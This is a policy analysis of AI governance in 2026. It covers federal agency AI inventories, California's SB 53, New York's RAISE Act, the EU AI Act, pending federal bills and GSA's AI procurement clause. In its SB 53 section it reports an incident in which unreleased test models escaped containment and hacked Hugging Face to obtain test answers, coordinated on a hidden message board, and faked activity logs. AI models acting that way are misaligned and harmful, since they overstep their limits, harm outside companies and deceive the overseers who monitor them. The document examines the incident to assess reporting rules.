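Outsiders have few ways to check what an agency leaves out of its inventory. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried running about 3,000 public documents from American and Chinese government-related sources through software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged hardly any of the text from 2021, but by 2026 it flagged about 10 percent of the text in *Military Review*, a US Army journal. The Pentagon publishes no inventory, so this method can reveal use that a government hasn't disclosed. But detectors make mistakes, and we can learn little about how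 an army makes decisions from an essay in its journal. The method also can't show whether anyone tested the AI before using it.

### Failure, or too little checking?

This record can be read as evidence that self-regulation fails. OMB told agencies to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI, and after two deadlines most deployed high-impact uses still had gaps in their public records. The agencies classify their own tools, choose their own reviewers and approve their own waivers. DHS, which has some of the government's most coercive uses of AI, was months late.

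A more hopeful reading is that the rules work when agencies must publish something and an outsider checks it. The number of agencies reporting individual uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. The Small Business Administration finally published its list about two months before FedScoop covered GAO's critical report, presumably aware of GAO's review. FedScoop could spot the deleted safeguard entries at DHS only because the department had published the earlier version.

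The second reading fits the evidence better, but only for disclosure. Outside attention has led agencies to publish more, but there is much less evidence that it has made their AI safer. Neither GAO nor a reporter can order an agency to switch off a tool. OMB has more authority but too few staff. Friedler and Selbst point out that its one technical office could not supervise thousands of uses, which is partly why the memos prescribe procedures that are easy to check. An agency could therefore follow every procedure and still use a tool that wrongly flags people for fraud.

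Some agencies may be unable to comply rather than unwilling. Langevin contrasts DHS, which has its own system for assessing AI risks, with a small agency that supervises offenders and was still writing its procedure for waivers. Hiring has not helped, as Brookings reported in April 2026 that it had found only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. But lack of capacity is a poor excuse for DHS, because it was late despite having its own system.

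Canadian agencies instead fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score. Friedler and Selbst explain that higher scores bring stricter requirements and more senior approval. At the highest risk level, the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, decides. Agencies must also publish the assessments, which gives outsiders more to examine than a row of yes-or-no answers. But an agency can lower its score by promising precautions, so it has some control over how strict its requirements are.

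OMB could fix some of the American problems without a new statute. It could reject any downgrade that lacks a published reason, keep deleted answers visible, and ask GAO or an agency's inspector general to test a sample of high-impact tools each year. These steps would make the rules for civilian agencies more credible, but they wouldn't affect military and intelligence uses, which agencies do not have to list and outsiders mostly can't see.

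## What laws on frontier developers require and how they have worked

Laws on frontier developers are newer than the rules for federal agencies, so there is less evidence of how well they work. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). The European Commission has been able to fine developers under the EU AI Act only since August, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but give them a lot of freedom over what to promise. California's law did not require a report when OpenAI's models hacked another company last summer.

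### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the computing total. This answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about what to count, but the text doesn't mention failed training runs.

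Most of the duties fall on large developers. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company can rewrite the framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

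Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

Both tiers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

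1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

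Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty section covers only large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

### New York and Europe

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that replaced most of it with California's model. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the main differences from California's SB 53 are a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office, inside the state's financial regulator, with broad power to write rules. Large developers will pay for the office. They must also file statements about their ownership and contacts or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to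 Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

Some of the differences between the California and New York laws come down to a few words. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (New York State Senate, 2026). A New York developer also needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Depending on how active the office is, New York's law could be much stricter than California's or almost identical to it. Illinois has also passed a frontier law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

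The European Union's AI Act covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

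A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details how companies can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter sets deadlines for first incident reports, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Under the chapter, companies should also use outside evaluators in most cases. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

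| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Providers of models above 10^25 operations |
| Published | Framework; report on each new model | Same as California | Training-data summary; safety documents go mainly to the Commission |
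| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |

A large developer faces much higher penalties in the EU than in California. A company with €20 billion in yearly turnover could owe the European Commission €600 million. In California it would risk $1 million for each violation, which might have little effect on a company that size.

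### What falls outside the laws

The company in the earlier example spends $3 billion a year on AI and trains a small model, with 5 × 10^24 operations, that is unusually good at hacking. SB 53 would cover the company if it had also trained a larger model. Even then, the framework, release reports and incident reports all concern "frontier models", and the small model doesn't qualify. SB 53 encourages the company to report an incident involving the small model but doesn't require it. An entity-based law of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan want could have covered both models. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend changes to the definitions, so the state may yet narrow this gap.

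The American laws also do very little about government users, so rules for state deployers would have to come from elsewhere. Both states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. New York's definition of a "person" who can be a developer covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a public laboratory that trained its own frontier model would apparently have no duties under the state's law.

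### The Hugging Face hack

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some unreleased models when they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, apparently to steal the test's answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a secret message board that other agents were using, and 700 joined the attack. Some of the agents faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realized that its own test was responsible.

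Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told state legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The first three kinds of incident didn't apply, since there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion.

It is harder to say whether the incident was of the fourth kind. Faking logs looks like deception that undermines monitoring, and the exception for tests may not have applied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI. The state would still have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which reasonable people could dispute. Either way, a law's reporting threshold is too high if it leaves the government arguing over whether 700 agents hacking a company is reportable.

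Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and none of them triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned about the breakouts because the companies chose to disclose them.

Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could decide what outside researchers examined. It invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had noticed something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed, Mission Local reports, not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company had responded properly, which are the questions a regulator would most want answered.

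State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress at the time, so he had an interest in saying so. Still, SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, and both are directly relevant to what went wrong. A yearly audit could easily have missed a test that lasted a few weeks, but an auditor might have discovered before the test began that OpenAI's containment was weak.

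### Investigations and the quality of disclosures

Nobody outside the state government can say how many incident reports California has received. Reports go through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, and Cal OES's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. Developers' frameworks are public, but SB 53 creates no central register of them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for this area, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

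In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI found its own safety rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the possible violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

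After the Hugging Face hack, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and in late September served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). If Cal OES is right that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, any case under SB 53 would need another basis, such as a false statement or a failure to follow the framework. Bonta appears to have taken no further public action since the subpoena. The Commission's fining powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge them.

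Reviewers mostly find the disclosure requirements too easy to satisfy. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with a set of principles for AI and concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The analysis appeared in January, days after the law took effect, so its criticism applies to the text of the law, not to what companies later published. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) goes further, arguing that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information.

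Employees could correct some of this, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only staff who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who noticed faked logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow wording to late amendments.

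### Do disclosure duties change behavior?

The best argument for SB 53 is that it made companies' safety promises legally binding. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked bad publicity, and now it also risks a lawsuit. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published something to compare its conduct with. At least one company has also acted as a safety framework should make it act. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security.

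The law probably deserves little credit for that pause, because OpenAI had just had a very public containment failure, which was reason enough to be careful. The existence of the frameworks isn't evidence that the law worked either, since California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published them voluntarily.

The evidence that these laws have not worked is stronger. SB 53 had been in force for more than four months when OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and the agents still attacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said the company seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs. That is one critic's view of one company, but it concerns the risk from internal use that frameworks are supposed to address.

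Fining companies for breaking their own promises may also encourage them to promise less, because a vague framework is much harder to violate than a precise one. Two New York State Senate bills respond to this problem. One (New York State Senate, 2026) would require the new office to write minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, and the other deals with outside verification.

So far SB 53 has probably done more to help outsiders criticize developers than to make developers safer, and federal agencies' inventories had a similar effect. But an attorney general can sue a developer for not following its framework, while M-25-21 has no equivalent for an agency that skips a test.

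In the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend disclosure on other grounds. Like Winter and Bullock, they worry about regulating too early or too late, and they argue that the evidence one law produces can improve the next. They seem right about the purpose of SB 53. But the most useful evidence of 2026 came from incidents that the law didn't require anyone to report, and Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs more information about serious incidents.

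### California's next step

Newsom responded to the breakouts in September with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also recently signed two auditing laws, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 provides for government-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, which Moses says will start in 2029.

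The recommendations that followed in November, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state write the baseline standards and require companies to get independent testing during training as well as before release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

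These are only recommendations. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would probably start in 2028. Moses says an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, could speed this up.

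### The federal bills and the fight over state law

Congress could replace much of this before California finishes. Three federal proposals from 2026 would regulate frontier developers by different means:

| Proposal | Main mechanism | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Published frameworks and audits, with liability of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal rules, and licensed auditors for the very largest developers | Introduced 23 July and sent to two House committees |
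| Senate draft | Duty of care and a power to block releases | No published text by mid-September |

The Great American AI Act draft uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Its penalties are much heavier, at up to $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted a month could cost a developer $30 million.

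Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led that draft and then introduced the FRONTIER Act as part of the same effort. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which SB 53 does not set, and license the auditors. The auditors would assess the largest companies continually, so they might notice a badly contained test while it was still running.

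The Senate draft would go further in one respect, by imposing a duty of care that would make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests, according to Stan. A power to block releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The duty of care might have helped if it covered testing, but the senators had not published the relevant wording.

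Preemption has been the hardest issue. The June draft's three-year ban would cover only state rules on developing AI models, so states could still regulate use and deployment. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no distinction in the bill between federalizing a law and preempting it.

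The distinction might not matter much for existing duties, since the draft would keep similar ones at the federal level, but it would matter a great deal for California's next law. Required testing during training and a cap on self-improvement look like rules on development, so California probably couldn't adopt them until the three years were up. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turns the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". Supporters of a single standard have a reasonable point about duplication, because a developer will soon have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within three. A federal floor could standardize the forms and deadlines and still let states demand more. House plans from November would roughly take that approach, keeping stronger state laws.

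Without waiting for Congress, the White House issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies must still comply unless Congress preempts the law or a court blocks it.

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again.

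## Can government purchasing rules reach private developers?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier developers, but federal agencies buy their models and can set conditions on the sale. Using government purchases to shape AI products and companies is called procurement-based governance. If it worked well, it would matter less whether rules bound government users or developers first, because limits on what agencies may buy would also limit what developers could sell them. The newest federal conditions apply to developers, but they mostly cover the products the government buys and don't cover internal work such as the testing that led to the Hugging Face hack.

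### How a condition spreads

In the earlier example, a benefits agency buys a fraud-detection tool from a contractor, which built it around a frontier developer's model. A condition in that contract has to get through four steps before it changes what other customers receive:

1. The agency's contracting officer puts the condition in the contract with the contractor.
2. The contractor puts a matching condition in its own agreement with the developer. Procurement lawyers call this "flow-down".
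3. The developer changes its model, its testing or its paperwork to comply.
4. The developer gives everyone the changed model, because a separate government version would cost more to maintain.

Any of these steps can fail. A small contractor has little bargaining power over a company like OpenAI. The developer may write a new document without changing the model. Developers already sell separate government editions, such as Claude for Government, so a change made for federal agencies may not reach other customers.

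Other buyers can also copy the government's terms. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private companies to borrow parts of the federal clause when they renew their AI contracts, though "without assuming GSA's bargaining power". This is one blogger's advice, and it's too early to know whether many companies will follow it.

### Instructions to federal buyers

In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22, that tell agencies what to ask for. M-25-22 directs them to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, and to avoid depending on one vendor. GSA wrote its contract clause to carry out M-25-22, as Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

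M-26-04, from December 2025, covers the content of language models' answers. It carries out President Trump's order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with a memo for its own buyers. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo supplies templates for choosing which documents to demand, telling bidders what to submit and writing the requirements into the final contract. Each part of the military must follow the White House principles but can adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase. According to an attachment, buyers will usually get more information from companies closer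 to the original developer. An agency that buys through two layers of contractors may therefore learn very little about how the developer trained the model.

M-26-04 is an attempt to use government purchasing to influence how developers build their models. It shows that the government is willing to make demands about a model's behavior, but so far those demands have mainly concerned politics.

### The GSA clause

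GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, contains the most detailed federal conditions on AI suppliers. Since October 2026, GSA's contracting officers have had to include it in new contracts, and they may add it to older ones. GSA's general rules call for "appropriate consideration" when an officer changes an existing contract (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*), so the government may have to give the supplier something in return.

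The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, a document tool containing a language model, or a similar product in which the model is a material feature. The product must also take in or produce government data. The benefits agency's fraud tool would qualify if the agency bought it through GSA, because it reads claimants' files and relies mainly on the language model.

**Notice of weaker safeguards.** The contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers less accurate. It must also explain the change's purpose, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the rule doesn't require advance warning.

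Suppose the developer updates the model on 2 March, and the new version is easier to hijack through instructions hidden in a claimant's documents. If nobody discovers the problem until 30 March, the notice is due on 6 April, after the agency has used the less secure version for five weeks. A supplier that never checks for such problems may never owe a notice.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting violations covers only "material" ones, and the contractor is the first to judge which are material. A contractor that finds a supplier has been training a commercial model on claimants' files should report this within three days. The contractor could more easily persuade itself that a late notice or a missing log is too minor to report.

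The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". It can test the system as its employees use it, which matters because a contractor's settings can make a product behave quite differently from the developer's original model. The contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for these tests.

The right to test is probably the most useful part for safety because it lets an agency check a supplier's claims itself, but someone has to write and run the tests. When a supplier plans to replace a model, it must also make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava notes that this kind of evaluation period is only useful to customers who have their own test suite. CAISI can help GSA with some evaluations,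 but it can't write a test of disability claims for every benefits office.

The government has a broad legal right to stop using the model at any time without first proving a violation, but an agency that has built its claims process around one tool would also be suspending its own work. Will reports that if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failures, the contractor may owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order.

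Under the flow-down requirement, the contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data and design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. It must also make its best efforts to vet them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers would normally be covered, because claimants' files pass through its systems. If the contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never sees the files and has no duties under the clause.

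Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing to GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for protecting privacy, but the obligation to prevent dangerous abilities should fall on whoever trained the model, because they had the best chance to remove those abilities.

The clause takes precedence over a supplier's terms of service and other commercial agreements where they conflict. Otherwise a supplier could promise seven days' notice in the contract and withdraw that promise in a click-through agreement. But many developers also put their limits on dangerous uses in their terms of service, so a clause with this priority could override those limits too, as an early draft would have done.

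### From "any lawful purpose" to narrower terms

GSA released its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. The draft would have given the government a license to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the AI "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies, although the supplier would not have had to retrain the model.

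If a department had asked the model to search lawfully purchased location data for people who attended a protest, the developer could not have justified a refusal by citing its own rule against mass surveillance. The law firm Baker Botts also pointed out that developers often make a model refuse because it can't answer reliably, so removing the refusals could violate the draft's own requirement that answers be truthful.

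In June GSA replaced the license with one limited to the purposes of each contract and to features that the supplier sells commercially, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The other main terms also changed:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI sold to the government or used to perform the contract | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products | Language models the government is buying, including productivity tools |
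| What to report within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Any known failure to follow the clause | Material violations of the clause |
| Suppliers covered | Anyone whose AI the contractor uses | Four defined roles, including the model's developer | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" that name diversity programs as a dogma | The same principles without that example | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective; some documents on request |
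| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

Jenner & Block (2026) describe the March draft's broad scope, and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) covers the June reporting duty.

Suppliers won many of these changes. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 75 comments arrived over the summer. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed the agency's authority to write a government-wide one. A contractors' association similarly argued that its members couldn't guarantee the neutrality of models they didn't build.

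These objections are partly right. A contractor that rents a model can't inspect its training, so a strict duty would mostly make it liable for things it couldn't prevent. But the contractor can choose another model, and it is the only company that has a direct agreement with the agency. If the contractor has no responsibility for the model and the developer is outside the contract, the agency can't hold anyone to account. The final clause combines flow-down with "best efforts", which is a reasonable compromise, though "best efforts" will be hard to enforce.

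Civil liberties groups also preferred the final version. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it gives officials less opportunity to use the clause as a political weapon (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still objected to testing for "unsolicited ideological content", which administrations could define very differently. The right to test could reveal an unsafe model, but it could also let an official pressure a developer whose model gives unwelcome answers.

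### The company's own AI

The final clause normally does not apply to a contract if the supplier uses AI only on its internal systems. A contracting officer can specify otherwise, but only for that contract. Suppose a frontier developer sells the government a chatbot while its engineers test a much more capable model that nobody outside the company can use. The clause covers the chatbot, but the developer does not have to notify the government about the unreleased model, even if that model's safeguards fail, or let the government test it.

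OpenAI's summer tests were of this kind. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and there is no sign that they were processing government data, so the GSA clause would not have required a report even if it had been in force. The March draft covered AI that a contractor used to perform its contract, but not a developer's separate research.

Contracts can be broader than this. Inside Government Contracts (2026) describes another clause, on contractors' own diversity programs, that the federal government began using in April 2026. Agencies were to stop doing business with contractors whose diversity activities discriminate by race, and to change existing contracts by 24 July. The clause covers how a company treats people, whatever it sells. The government could use the same method to require every AI supplier to secure its unreleased models or report dangerous failures during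 internal tests.

Such conditions have legal limits. Presidents usually base them on a 1949 statute about economical and efficient purchasing. When President Biden used it in 2021 to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several federal appeals courts kept the requirement blocked. A rule on securing model weights would be more closely connected to what the government buys, since a thief who studied a stolen model could find ways to attack the agencies using it. A rule about experiments with a model no agency will ever use would be harder to defend.

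### How much is a federal contract worth?

The government's leverage depends partly on how much a developer would lose by refusing to sell to it. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with a ceiling of $200 million each. Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing put its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, and OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion. Multiplying by four gives a yearly rate:

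| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, times four | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| $200 million as a share of that | 0.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Days of revenue needed to earn $200 million | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| A fine of 3 percent of yearly revenue | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

The last row uses the maximum fine rate for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. At these revenues, the EU could fine Anthropic about ten times the most it could have earned from the Pentagon agreement.

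Even these small percentages probably overstate what the Pentagon paid. They are based on ceilings, which are the most the government may spend, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it made the award. Anthropic's agreement was also meant to last two years, which would halve its yearly value.

But the calculation leaves out all other government sales. Civilian agencies buy models through GSA's OneGov program, the military buys some through contractors, and state and local governments buy them too. Anthropic's new OneGov deal, for example, gives agencies 40 percent off its usage prices with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Without a minimum, nobody can tell in advance how much the deal will be worth.

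AI companies may have stronger reasons than revenue to sell to the government. Under its previous deal, Anthropic charged the government $1 per user, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. Companies that sell at such prices probably want future customers, a good reputation or influence in Washington. They might accept demanding conditions to keep those benefits, although the low prices also make agencies more dependent on these companies. A government blacklisting can also scare off private customers, particularly defense contractors.

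The cost of the condition also matters. Sending a notice within seven days costs a large developer almost nothing, so even a small contract would justify it. Delaying a new model for three months could cost billions, and no company would accept that loss to keep a $200 million agreement. Purchasing rules are therefore best suited to cheap precautions, unless many governments and large private buyers demand the same thing.

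Some companies depend much more on public money. A small firm that sells face recognition only to police forces would lose all its customers if those forces stopped buying from it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's law for frontier developers would not cover such a firm, so purchasing rules could fill that gap. The government has much more leverage over specialized suppliers than over the companies that train the most capable models.

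### When federal buying changed a market, and when it didn't

Federal purchasing has sometimes changed products for everyone. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency introduced the Energy Star label for computers that use little power when idle. The next year President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that qualified. The government was then the world's largest buyer of computers, and within a few years most new models on the American market met the standard. The order was probably not the only reason, since many manufacturers had joined the program before it was issued. Manufacturers also had little reason to build a separate model for the government, because they could borrow power-saving technology already used in laptops and other customers welcomed lower electricity bills.

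The government had much less success with computer networks. From 1990 it required agencies to buy network products that supported a set of international standards called OSI. Manufacturers added OSI support to win federal sales, but many agencies got waivers or kept using TCP/IP, the rival standards behind the internet. TCP/IP already worked and connected them to more people. In 1995 the government dropped the requirement.

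OSI completed the first three steps of the mechanism. Agencies put the condition in their contracts and manufacturers changed their products, but other customers didn't want the changed products and even the agencies often didn't use them. An AI safeguard could fail in the same way if a developer added it to a government edition and officials switched it off because it slowed their work. A model that is harder to hijack is more like an Energy Star computer, because banks and hospitals also want one.

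### What suppliers disclose

Many purchasing rules, including M-26-04, rely on documents from suppliers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what suppliers write. It examines the AI FactSheet, a form written by the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local. The form has 23 open questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and test results. More than 300 public bodies use it, and vendors generally have to complete one to join the coalition or sell to its members.

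The researchers collected 39 completed forms submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored each form from one to three on several topics, using a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received full marks on that topic. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data, often because the vendor gave an answer such as "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images showed. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though most of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. One vendor that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing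 what the test contained. None of the reported tests used a public dataset that an agency could have used to test a competitor's product.

The interviews suggest why. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. Vendors also worry about lawsuits and about revealing secrets to competitors. Agencies have trouble judging the answers. One local finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming". The coalition mainly checks that each form is complete.

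The forms can still be a useful starting point. If a vendor writes that human reviewers deal with bias, a buyer can ask who they are and how often they overrule the software. Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors and agencies both valued this kind of conversation, but recommend adding tests or outside reviews because a form alone can't show whether a product is safe.

The study's researchers worked with the coalition as volunteers, though that doesn't seem to have made them lenient. The study is also limited as evidence about frontier developers, because most of the vendors interviewed had fewer than 200 employees and sold specialized tools, such as software that summarizes surveys. A large developer has more staff to complete a form and probably already publishes more about its models. But it has the same reasons to keep its training data secret, and GSA's June draft expressly let suppliers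 withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. These limits on disclosure are another reason to think GSA's right to test will be more valuable than the documents it collects.

### State purchasing under federal preemption

If Congress preempts state laws on AI development, states may still be able to set conditions when they buy AI. American courts distinguish between a state that regulates a market and one that buys from it. Under this market-participant doctrine, a federal law that displaces state regulation usually leaves the state free to choose its suppliers, much as a private company could.

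Two Supreme Court cases show the limit on government purchasing rules. In 1993 the Court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors on its Boston Harbor cleanup to accept a labor agreement, because the agency was managing its own project. In 1986 it had stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law. Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to what it was buying, which the Court treated as regulation.

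California is trying to use this power. In March 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state officials to propose certifications in which AI companies seeking state contracts would explain their safeguards against problems such as illegal content and harmful bias. Such a certification is fairly safe legally if it concerns the chatbot California is buying. But if the state refused to buy from any developer that didn't cap recursive self-improvement in its own laboratory, the condition would look much more like Wisconsin's.

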